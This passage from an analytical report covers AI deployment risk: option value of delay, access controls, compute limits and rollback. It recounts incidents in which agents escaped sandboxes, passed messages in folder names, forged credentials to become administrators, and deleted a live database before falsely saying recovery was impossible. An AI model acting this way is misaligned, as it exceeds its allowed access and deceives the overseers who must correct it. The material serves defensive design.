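If people can undo most of the damage, so that the loss is only 20, deploying now is worth 18 - 2 = 16, while waiting is still worth 9. Deploying now becomes the better decision, even though the chance of a flaw is the same, because the error does less lasting damage.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let p be the probability of a flaw, L the loss it causes, b the benefit per period and d the probability that the test catches a flaw. Assume that the test never rejects a sound system. Then deploying now is worth

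2(1 - p)b - pL,

and waiting, then deploying if the system passes, is worth

(1 - p)b - p(1 - d)L.

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

dpL > (1 - p)b.

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting one period. If the system stays in use for more than two periods, the later benefits appear in both plans and cancel out, so a long useful life is not a reason to skip the test.

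With a perfect test, the example gives 15 on the left and 9 on the right. If the test catches only half of all flaws, the left side falls to 7.5 and the decision reverses. The test has to catch more than 60 percent of flaws to justify the delay.

| Loss | Chance that the test catches a flaw | Worth of deploying now | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 percent | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 100 percent | 16 | 9 |
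| 150 | 50 percent | 3 | 1.5 |
| 150 | no test | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer pauses without an informative test, so it knows no more after waiting than before. Deploying for the one remaining period would be worth -6, so the developer does better not to deploy at all and earns nothing.

The condition compares only deploying now with waiting for a test, and both may be worse than never deploying. If the loss is 1,000, deploying now is worth -82, and waiting for a test that catches half of all flaws is worth -41. Deploying in the second period would have a positive value only if the test caught more than 91 percent of flaws.

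Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways. One is how much the option to postpone adds to the value of the best plan, which in the first case is 9 - 3 = 6. The other is how much the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Without the test, that person would never deploy and would get zero, so the information is worth 9. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they are equal only if waiting would have been at least as good as deploying even without new information. Neither is ever negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn.

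The argument so far has assumed that the information comes from something other than deployment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn its consequences only by developing. An oil company, for example, can't be sure what lies under the seabed until it drills a few wells. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anybody clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think most land decisions are more like the forest example.

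A developer can find many flaws in an AI system by testing it in a sandbox, but may have to release it to some users to learn how millions of people will use it. How widely to deploy it then depends on how quickly this information arrives. If a small release would reveal most of what a full one would, the developer should start with the small one.

### The first critical try

The loss is largest if a system could take control from the people who would otherwise correct it. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that aligning such a system has to work on the "first critical try". Engineers can lose several rockets and learn from each explosion, but if the first AI system capable of taking over has the wrong goals, it can prevent anyone from fixing them. Earlier tests will not have fully reproduced the conditions of that first try, because they will all have involved systems that couldn't take over.

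Christiano replied that this argument tends to combine two claims. He agreed with the first, that people may get only one try with a system able to take over, but not with the second, that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Researchers can study failures in weaker systems, create small versions of the feared failures on purpose, and see which methods work.

The 2026 incidents partly support him. They were survivable, and by replaying its transcripts Anthropic learned things about instructions and training that it can use on stronger models.

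It is harder to say whether such findings still hold for a system able to take over. A weak system may behave well only because misbehaving wouldn't work. A system might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's replays provide a little evidence against this second worry. Stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed how often Mythos 5 went ahead with its malicious package, so a simulated test would have predicted its real behaviour quite well. But the replays covered only one decision by one model, which had no plan to take over.

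Work on asking for help suggests that gradual deployment succeeds only if an AI system's behaviour, and the harm it could do, change smoothly as it becomes more capable. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1. A doctor can normally apply what she knows about one to the other, but not if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres. With AI, people get a warning if weaker systems try to take control and fail, but they may get none if the ability to take control arrives in one jump. An accidental expansion can cause such a jump, because it can multiply a system's resources overnight when its developers had planned to increase them in steps.

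If the benefit stays at 10 and the chance of a flaw at 10 percent, but the loss is a million, then by the formula deploying for one period is worthwhile only if the test misses fewer than about one flawed system in 11,000. Christiano is right that work on weaker systems helps, because it can both improve the test and make a flaw less likely. But it could help a great deal and still fall short of that standard. Nobody has a test for wrong goals with a measured miss rate anywhere near one in 11,000.

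### When waiting is also a risk

Delay can cause permanent losses too. If a system would discover new treatments, some patients will die in every period that its developer holds it back. Those deaths are part of b in the formula. In the example with a perfect test, doubling the benefit to 20 per period makes deploying now worth 21 and waiting worth 18, so the test no longer justifies the delay.

Anyone who makes this argument has to be equally thorough about L, which should include every later benefit that a catastrophe would prevent. If a catastrophe would end everything, L grows with the length of the future, whereas a one-period delay still loses only about one period's benefit. For the worst errors, waiting is therefore usually better, provided that it makes such an error noticeably less likely.

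That condition may not hold when several developers are competing. If a rival will release a system with the same flaw in the meantime, the developer that waits gives up the benefit without preventing the harm. One developer's delay then does little good unless the others agree to delay too.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The precautionary principle has influenced law in many countries. In its strongest form, it holds that governments should regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both, along with everything in between.

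This objection succeeds against a rule that considers only the risks of acting. But the option-value argument counts the losses on both sides and sometimes favours deploying at once, as it did when the loss was 20 or the test was poor. In a shorter article, Sunstein also grants that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. The objection does show that irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to wait. When both deploying and waiting could cause permanent harm, somebody has to estimate how much harm and how likely it is, and those estimates may be poor.

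The option-value argument seems to imply that the more people expect to learn later, the less they should commit now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this is true for an all-or-nothing irreversible choice. It also holds in his example of a planner who can pave over any share of some farmland but can never restore it. The better the information the planner expects, the less land he should pave today.

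For other partial commitments, however, expecting better information can favour either a smaller or a larger initial commitment. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm must buy machines before it knows its product's price, but can hire workers afterwards. If the firm expects a better forecast before it hires, it may want fewer machines, or it may want more to take full advantage of a high price. The choice depends partly on how easily workers can replace machines.

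Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the rule holds more widely than Epstein's results suggest. The smallest commitment doesn't always leave the most freedom later, so they argue that the test should be whether better information moves people towards the most flexible choice. By that test, they find that the rule holds in the case of the firm. They accept two exceptions, but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the rule fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

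Epstein's result matters more for buying servers than for giving an agent access that would let it do irreversible harm. Giving that access is close to an all-or-nothing choice, where better future information does favour waiting. Buying servers is more like buying machines. A developer that expects an informative test next year might sensibly buy more servers now, so that it can expand quickly if the result is good. The purchase risks the developer's money but not anyone's safety, as long as owning the servers doesn't become a reason to deploy after a bad result.

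### Whether safety measures only postpone the fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could make an eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so someone who cares about her should refuse.

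Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure will happen at some point, and they suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They expect the first such failure to be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens. Safety measures postpone that failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't adopt those measures.

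A safety measure that makes a failure less likely each year can increase the expected damage if the damage grows over time. Suppose a failure has a 50 percent chance of happening in any year until one does, and the damage it would do starts at 1 and grows by 20 percent a year. The expected damage from the first failure is 1.25. If a safety measure halves the yearly chance to 25 percent, the expected damage doubles to 2.5, because the failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

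An optimist could reply that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt it, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than random destruction. Even if safety and danger stayed roughly level, danwould sometimes get ahead, and that would be enough for disaster. Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a failure comes, but Cappelen and his colleagues answer that the same obstacles apply and that deaths cannot be undone.

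The third reply is that we shouldn't focus on the size of the first failure. Suppose that a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and that you can save only the village. You obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be the far larger one on the town. Cappelen and his colleagues agree about the village, but respond that the future of AI is less certain, and that a small early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one.

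This is a fair point, and also a reason to want early failures that people can survive. Developers can get many of these from testing. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that people would apply the lessons quickly enough, and the months that OpenAI and Anthropic took to recognise their incidents give that doubt some support.

The argument is weakest against measures that stop AI from becoming more powerful. Unlike chalk, which lets the climber go higher, a rope tied to the ground would stop her at four feet. In the calculation above, if a limit keeps the possible damage at 1, halving the yearly chance of failure delays the failure but doesn't increase the expected damage. Caps on compute and access limit the damage in this way if they hold. So does a decision not to deploy, unless the developer uses the time to build a more powerful system and then releases it without testing it any better.

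A monitor can easily lead a company to take larger risks. If it catches an agent's small mistakes, the company may feel able to give the agent more credentials and longer runs, and the first mistake the monitor misses will then do more harm. The company can avoid this by keeping the agent's limits unchanged when it adds the monitor, and raising them only after measuring how often the monitor misses mistakes.

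## Access controls and hard limits on compute

Caps on access and compute can limit the effects of an unforeseen error if they hold. Engineers worked out most of the rules for making them hold long before AI agents existed.

### Rules from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems, three of which matter most for agents.

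Least privilege means that each program and user gets only the access that the job requires. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, needs to read one folder, but doesn't need to delete files or send email. The rule doesn't prevent mistakes, but it limits the damage they can do. The credential that OpenAI's agents used to download software packages broke this rule, because it also let them store files and so leave messages. Deciding what access a program needs is often easier than finding out everything it can do with the access it has. After OpenAI withdrew the credential from new jobs, agents put their messages in folder names instead.

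Denial by default means a system refuses every request unless a rule allows it. Operators soon find out if they have left a useful website off a list of permitted sites, but they may not notice that a list of forbidden sites is missing a dangerous one until an agent goes there.

Developers who restrict an agent to a list of permitted sites also have to consider what those sites can do. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, its agents got a public screenshot service to run code they had written. The code fetched data from other sites, and the service returned the result as a picture, which the agents decoded. An agent with access to little more than that service could reach much of the internet.

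Complete mediation means that the system checks every request, including repeated ones. Suppose an agent gets permission in the morning to read a customer database, and the owner withdraws it at noon. If the software saves time by reusing the result of the morning's check, the agent can still read the database in the afternoon. Checking every request matters more for an agent that runs for days than for a program that finishes in a second.

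### Why a prompt is not a limit

An operator can write these rules in the agent's prompt, but the prompt doesn't enforce them. A model reads the rule and the request as parts of the same text, and a persuasive request or a persistent obstacle can lead it to break the rule. In the tests that Lee and Lee cite, unauthorised tool calls stopped completely only when software hid the forbidden tools from the agents.

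Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, studied a harder case, in which the agent may use a resource but the person making the request may not. They used a model to generate 900 requests that served an attacker's purposes, and ran them in simulated workplaces. Across four models, attacks succeeded 3.4 to 7.6 percent of the time when the attacker asked for the resource itself, such as a key, and 70 to 89.6 percent of the time when the attacker asked the agent to use the resource for them. An agent that refuses to reveal the key to a paid service may still run an outsider's job on that service. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy.

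The set-up probably explains part of this high rate, because the requests looked like ordinary work and the agents seem to have had little information about who was entitled to what. But adding a written safety policy to the agent's instructions didn't solve the problem. For one model, the policy cut the attackers' success rate from 84.1 percent to 57.1 percent. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 90.4 percent to 64.6 percent, so some of the improvement probably came from the agent doing less of everything.

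Zeng and colleagues built a check called ResGate that works outside the agent. A separate model identifies which resource a request would use and how. Ordinary code then checks that use against a fixed list of what the requester may do. The code takes the requester's identity from the login and ignores any claims in the request. With ResGate, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time, and the agent completed 89.3 percent of legitimate tasks.

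The list allowed attackers only to check a resource's status, so most of the attacks that got through must have been requests that the separate model misread. Attacks on private documents and other stored knowledge still succeeded 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for attacks that exploited an account's name or authority. The list was a hard limit, but the code applied it to the model's interpretation of each request. ResGate also checks only the user's opening request, so it would miss an instruction the agent later found in a file.

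### Proving that a right cannot leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every set of permissions an operator might grant, whether an agent could ever obtain a particular right.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each thing they might access, including the users and programs themselves. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. A typical command checks whether Sam owns a file and, if so, gives Joe the right to read it. Commands can also remove rights and create or destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell where it wasn't before.

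The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine:

- Each square of the tape is an account, and each account owns the next one along.
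- The symbol on a square is a right that the account holds over itself.
- The machine's current state is another right, which the account at the machine's current position holds over itself.
- Each command carries out one step of the machine by deleting some rights and entering others. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new account.

In this system, the right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always determine whether the right leaks could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible.

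The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a similar result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but any grammar that passes a certain test is guaranteed to be unambiguous, and most programming languages pass. An operator could likewise approve only systems that a cautious test proves safe, though this would mean rejecting some harmless ones.

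The theorem doesn't apply to some restricted models. If each command can make only one change, an algorithm can always decide whether a right leaks. But this restriction makes creating accounts almost useless, because the command that creates an account can't also give anyone a right to it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in the 1976 argument about how hard deciding this case is.

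If commands can't create anything, the table has only finitely many possible states. In principle a program could check them all, but in practice there may be far too many. With ten accounts, ten files and three kinds of right, the part of the table that covers the files has 300 yes-or-no entries, and so about 10^90 possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that no fundamentally easier method is likely to work in every case.

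Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, describes more useful restrictions. The take-grant model lets rights spread only by a few simple rules, and a program can quickly check whether a right can leak, but the model can't express many real policies. In another family of models, everything has a permanent type, such as "manager" or "worker", and the rules state which types can create which. If no chain of creation leads back to the type it started from, an algorithm can decide whether a right can leak. This also works if a type can create more of its own type, as long as each new member starts with roughly no more rights than its creator. Except for the take-grant model, these results assume that nobody permanently loses a right. Sandhu argues that this is seldom a problem, because a worst-case analysis can ignore any removal that someone could later reverse.

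An operator can apply this restriction to agents. A managing agent may start workers if the workers can't start managers. An agent may rent a server and start another agent there only if the new agent and its server together get no more rights than the old agent has. A server that comes with a powerful default credential breaks the restriction.

The operator also has to decide whom to leave out of the analysis. A file's owner can always share it, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users from the table before asking whether a right can leak. If the operator removes the agent as a trusted user, the analysis will miss leaks that the agent could cause, which are the ones it was meant to find.

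Even a complete proof covers only the rules the operator knows about and assumes that the software enforces them correctly. OpenAI's agents became administrators through a software flaw that no study of the intended permissions would have revealed. An agent on the open internet can also sign up for services whose rules its operator has never seen.

### Authorising what an agent acquires

Zhu and Wang avoid the general problem by covering only kinds of acquisition that the operator has registered in advance, and by using checks that always finish. A program called a broker sits between the agent and its suppliers and handles each acquisition in six steps. In their example, the agent may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server.

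1. Propose: the agent asks for the server. The broker checks that the task permits such a purchase and records the exact request.
2. Reserve: the broker sets the twenty dollars aside, so that no other agent can spend the same money.
3. Dispatch: the broker sends the order under a unique key, so that a retry can't create a duplicate.
4. Quarantine: the provider delivers the access details, and the broker puts them in a vault that the agent can't open.
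5. Resolve: the broker checks with the provider what the details actually allow. In this case they are an administrator credential that works on outside networks. If the provider's answer leaves something open, the broker assumes the most powerful possibility or refuses.
6. Activate: the broker compares the credential with what the task permits. The credential is too powerful, so it stays in the vault, even though the payment was valid and within budget.

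If the credential had passed, the agent would have received only a reference to it. The broker would then have checked each use, as complete mediation requires.

The last step also considers everything the agent already holds. An operator might let an agent either read confidential files or publish to the web, but not both. Checking each request on its own would approve both, but the broker refuses whichever comes second. A refund doesn't make room for another credential, because the broker counts the old one until it has proof that it no longer works.

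Large cloud services already separate some of these decisions. According to Zhu and Wang, Amazon's service has one permission for starting a server and another for giving it a role, which determines what the server can access. Google's service requires separate permission to attach an identity to a new resource. An operator can use these controls now, but each works only on its own provider's service.

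The system passed every test, but all the cases were prepared. It accepted all 20 harmless acquisitions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simplified checks, which looked only at facts such as price or permission to place an order, accepted every unsafe case, but Zhu and Wang had designed those cases to pass them. In a more realistic test, they sent 18 requests from parts of two real agent programs, Codex and Gemini CLI, to a system that started software containers on a local machine. Both harmless requests succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. No AI model chose the actions, no money was spent and no cloud provider took part. The tests show that the checks work as designed, but not how often they would stop a real agent or hinder its work.

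The guarantees depend on 11 assumptions, some of them demanding. One is that providers accurately report what each resource can do. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public specifications and other sources for each of the 39 facts their broker needs, and did not find the fact in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks. The broker could get some of these facts by inspecting a resource directly, but providers would probably have to disclose much more than they do now.

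Every acquisition must also go through the broker. This rules out giving the agent an unrestricted command line or direct network access, which many useful agents have. OpenAI's agents found the Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, so the acquisition would never have gone through a broker that handles orders. The proposal suits an agent that buys things openly and receives more than anyone expected, but an operator also needs network limits to stop an agent that finds or steals access.

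### Limits that stop an agent and limits that only report

Operators have several ways to limit compute, and they do very different things when an agent reaches them.

| Limit | What happens at the limit | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alert | Someone receives a message | Everything, until a person acts |
| Hard quota | The provider refuses further requests | Servers that are already running |
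| Time limit | Software ends the agent's run | Servers and accounts the agent created elsewhere |
| Cap on parallel copies | No further copy can start | Existing copies, and replacements as they finish |
| Expiring credential | The service rejects the old credential | The agent, and any other access it has obtained |

A spending alert does not stop an agent from spending, so the bill keeps growing until somebody reacts. An agent that spends $270 an hour, as the one on the DN42 network may have done, costs another $2,160 if the alert arrives overnight and its owner reads it eight hours later.

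Budget tools at the large cloud companies have traditionally sent alerts by default, and customers have had to set up any automatic stop themselves. A setting called a "budget" or "limit" may therefore only send alerts. Providers change these tools, so the most reliable check is to set a very low limit on a test account, exceed it and see whether anything stops.

A hard quota stops growth only in the quantity it measures. A quota of 64 servers blocks the 65th but leaves the first 64 running and adding to the bill. A token quota halts the agent, which can't act without its model, but not the servers the agent has rented. Parallel copies can also exceed a shared quota if each checks the balance before any has spent anything. If ten copies each see $100 left and each start a $100 job, they will spend $1,000. The reservation step in Zhu and Wang's proposal prevents this.

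Time limits need to cover the whole task. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a 24-hour limit shut down the target machine but not the agent, which then searched the internet for its target. A single limit on both would have ended the run before the search began.

A cap on parallel copies limits how fast a system works, but not how much it does in total. An agent limited to ten copies at a time can still make 10,000 attempts to leave its sandbox if new copies keep replacing those that finish. The operator therefore also needs a cap on total attempts or tokens, and the count has to include copies that run under other account names.

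An expiring credential limits how long a leaked or forgotten key remains useful. But long tasks need some way to renew access, and the renewal system can have flaws. In June, OpenAI's agents sent a forged administrator credential to the part of the package store that renews credentials. It should have rejected the forgery, but it returned a genuine administrator credential. An agent then used the genuine credential to create a permanent account, which would have kept working after every credential involved had expired.

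A careful operator combines these limits. A token quota and a time limit end the agent's run, a server quota limits what it can create, and a clean-up program deletes whatever is left. Alerts are useful at a lower level, such as half the quota, so that a person has time to investigate before anything stops.

### OpenAI's restrictions after July 2026

OpenAI's new restrictions also cover indirect routes to the internet, such as the package store that its agents had used. High-risk or untrusted jobs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except one that supplies cached web pages for specific tasks. Other research jobs can also use this service, and can fetch live pages through it if OpenAI approves the individual case.

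An exception for a web cache needs care because agents may be able to use it to change other sites. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents on an unrelated job did this to Hugging Face through the company's earlier web cache. Using credentials they had found online, they created a repository and then a small program that relayed their traffic to other sites. A service that only returns stored copies of pages would prevent this, because nothing the agent sends reaches the real site. A service that fetches live pages would have to block requests that change anything, and even then an agent could send out a little information in the addresses it requests.

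OpenAI now requires high-risk jobs to run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole computing cluster. The company also aims to stop a job, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. Automated probes and decoys are meant to show whether the barriers work.

When OpenAI described these measures, it was still developing some of them, including tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once and a system that would end an evaluation if on-call staff didn't respond to an alert. The automatic stop applies denial by default to running jobs, since a job continues only if somebody decides that it should. It would not have stopped the run on 27 June, because responders looked at that alert.

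### What tight limits cost

Many organisations give AI agents authority before defining its limits. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 70 percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Although 84 percent said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent took.

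Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only about a quarter named explicitly defined agent permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI system were among the most popular choices.

Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software that restricts what programs on a network can reach, so it benefits from this view. The survey also relied on people's accounts of their own organisations and didn't measure the permissions their agents hold. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a blocked task causes problems immediately, whereas excess access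 may never cause any.

Writing precise permissions also takes a lot of work. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent whose rules would have to list every destination a customer might mention. The paper's system instead records the agent's activity during a trial period and uses the records to generate rules for the kinds of input each tool accepts and the order in which the agent may use its tools. The order matters because two actions that are harmless on their own can do harm together, as when an agent exports confidential data to a file and then emails the file.

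The method assumes that nothing goes wrong during the trial. If it had been applied to OpenAI's agents in May, it might have classed leaving messages in the package store as normal. It can also block a legitimate action that didn't come up during the trial. Abaev and colleagues allow for manual review of unusual inputs, and an operator would do well to review common ones too, because an agent may regularly use access that it doesn't need.

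Blocking can also create risk, since several of the 2026 incidents began when an agent couldn't finish its task. An operator who tightens a limit should check that the task is still possible and that the agent can quit.

Asking a person to approve each action avoids many wrong refusals, but it doesn't work for long runs. Approving the 1,800 or so actions that Claude Opus 4.7 took before it turned to a real company would have taken about five hours at ten seconds each. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is also likely to stop reading them (approval fatigue), and the approvals then slow the agent down without making it safer.

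It makes more sense to ask for approval only when an action would give the agent new access or do something that nobody could undo. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Using a reviewing model would take up less of people's attention, but the model can be wrong or misled, so it can't replace a quota or a firewall.

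Central controls also make many agents depend on one component. OpenAI's package store was partly a safety measure, because it let agents get software without contacting public sites directly. Agents used it to exchange messages and to get out of their environment, and when they overloaded it, everyone who relied on it lost the service. Zhu and Wang's broker would hold every credential its agents acquired, so a single flaw in the broker could expose all those credentials.

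Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to require two separately held keys, so that no single accident or deception can open the lock. OpenAI's two layers of network control follow the same idea. The second layer adds protection only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. If each layer misses one escape attempt in 100 and the failures are independent, about one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If both layers run the same software and share a flaw, one attempt in 100 still gets through.

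## Making an AI system's actions reversible

Some mistakes will get past every limit, so operators also need ways to undo them. In the earlier example of a possibly flawed AI system, cutting the lasting damage from 150 to 20 was enough to make immediate deployment the better choice. An operator can reduce lasting damage by restricting the agent to actions that people can undo and preparing for recovery before it acts.

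### Which actions people can undo

The table sorts seven common actions by whether someone can restore the earlier state, compensate for the change, or do neither.

| Action | Usual class | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | Restorable | Bring back the saved version | Nothing, if nobody used the new version |
| Deleting data | Restorable with a backup, otherwise neither | Restore the backup | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
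| Making a payment | Compensable | Refund | Fees, delay and whatever the recipient did meanwhile |
| Sending a message | Compensable if it was wrong, neither if it was secret | Send a correction | The reader's knowledge of what it said |
| Publishing code | Partly compensable | Withdraw it and warn users | Copies that people have downloaded or run |
| Leaking a password or key | Compensable for the key, neither for what it exposed | Cancel the key and issue another | Whatever somebody read or copied with it |
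| Releasing model weights | Neither | None | Every copy, and every modified version |

The same action can belong to different classes in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored a draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. It did not restore a draft in a rich-text editor in any of the three browsers.

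They also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. They labelled 115 of the 203 tools that change anything (57 percent) irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 labels with an AI system's help, only about half of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest were more severe.

Disclosure is the hardest action to undo because its effects lie in places the operator doesn't control. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo a leak. The operator would have to erase every copy, including what people remember, and could never be sure of having found them all. Acting quickly helps only a little. The malicious package from Anthropic's tests was online for less than an hour and still ran on 15 systems.

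Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it on their own machines. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, add a filter or cut off one user. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this to the copies that people already have, and other people can train those copies to ignore their safeguards. The developer also can't recall these copies if someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after the release.

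### Building an undo function

Suppose an agent has to correct 40 addresses in a customer database and email those customers. Before it starts, software takes a snapshot, a record of the current state. Many systems avoid copying everything by using copy-on-write, which keeps the old version of a piece of data only when something is about to change it.

A snapshot has to cover running programs as well as files, or restoring it can change files that a program is still using. *DeltaBox* (2026) compares existing methods and finds that none fully covers both. A common kind of file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to make and up to a second to restore, but it doesn't save running programs. A snapshot from Firecracker, a tool for running virtual machines, takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and saves the programs but not the files. DeltaBox is a sandbox designed to restore both within milliseconds.

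Next, the software runs the agent's work as a transaction, an idea from databases. The agent changes a private copy, and its emails wait in an outbox. A program, a second model or a person then checks the result. If the agent has changed 40,000 addresses instead of 40, the software discards the copy and the emails, and no customer notices. If the result passes, the software commits it, making the changes live and sending the emails.

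Once an email can no longer be recalled, the operator can only compensate for it. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long job in which each step has a matching action that offsets it. SagaLLM (2025) applies sagas to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while planning the job and runs them in reverse order if a step fails.

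*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a fuller procedure:

1. If the fault looks temporary, the software tries the failed step again.
2. If that doesn't work, it has the model look for another way to do the step.
3. If that fails too, it reads the log of completed actions and works out which depended on which.
4. It compensates for the dependent actions first. For example, it would cancel an order before closing the account that placed it.
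5. It gives the agent a report of what it has undone, so that the agent can make a new plan.

Each step of the job needs a working compensating action. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a check. Restoring the local files doesn't affect the server, which keeps running until something tells the provider to shut it down.

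Rolling back an agent's memory can also make it repeat actions. Zhai and colleagues point out that software can always roll back what an agent knows by cutting the end off its context, but can only partly roll back the outside world. An agent that has paid a supplier and then returns to an earlier checkpoint may forget the payment and pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system records which ones have already taken effect. An agent that forgets a failed attempt is also more likely to repeat it, so *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its environment together but keeps information from earlier attempts.

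Delayed deletion protects data even when an agent acts outside any transaction. The service hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, such as 48 hours. This uses extra storage, and it's unsuitable when someone needs to destroy data immediately, for example because a stranger is reading it.

The last protection is a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. The operator keeps it in a separate account, and the agent's machine can add new copies but can't change or delete old ones. Someone also has to practise restoring it, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

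### What undo costs and how well it works

Undoing an action can be very fast. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, rolled back prepared failures in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, without using an AI model. Protecting every operation adds more delay. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing* measured an overhead of 14.5 percent, or about 1.8 seconds per operation, which is acceptable for most office work but not for high-speed trading.

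There is much less evidence on how often recovery succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. None reported how often recovery worked after data had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Benchmarks for recovery, such as *SecondChance* (2026), have since started to appear.

In small, controlled tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the snapshot worked in all four cases where nobody else had edited the file after the agent. In eight other cases somebody had, and restoring the snapshot erased that person's work every time. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's change, succeeded in the four of those eight cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four the edits overlapped, and the method left them for a person to resolve.

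They found the same problem in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Its usual undo removes the most recent saved change. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, the undo removed the colleague's change from the project's history and kept the agent's. So a test of an undo function should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

### The Replit and PocketOS databases

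In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. SaaStr says it had told the agent to change nothing and had given it eleven warnings in capital letters.

The app used one database for both development and live data. The agent already had access to that database, so it didn't have to find or steal a credential. SaaStr admits it never suspected that development and live data shared a database.

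The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post on X that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may refer to the same rollback, since Lemkin tried it himself after the agent had ruled it out. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation.

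The rollback works because Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, uses copy-on-write and typically stores up to seven days of changes. Replit can therefore open a database as it was at any moment in that period. After the incident, Replit separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the development ones by default.

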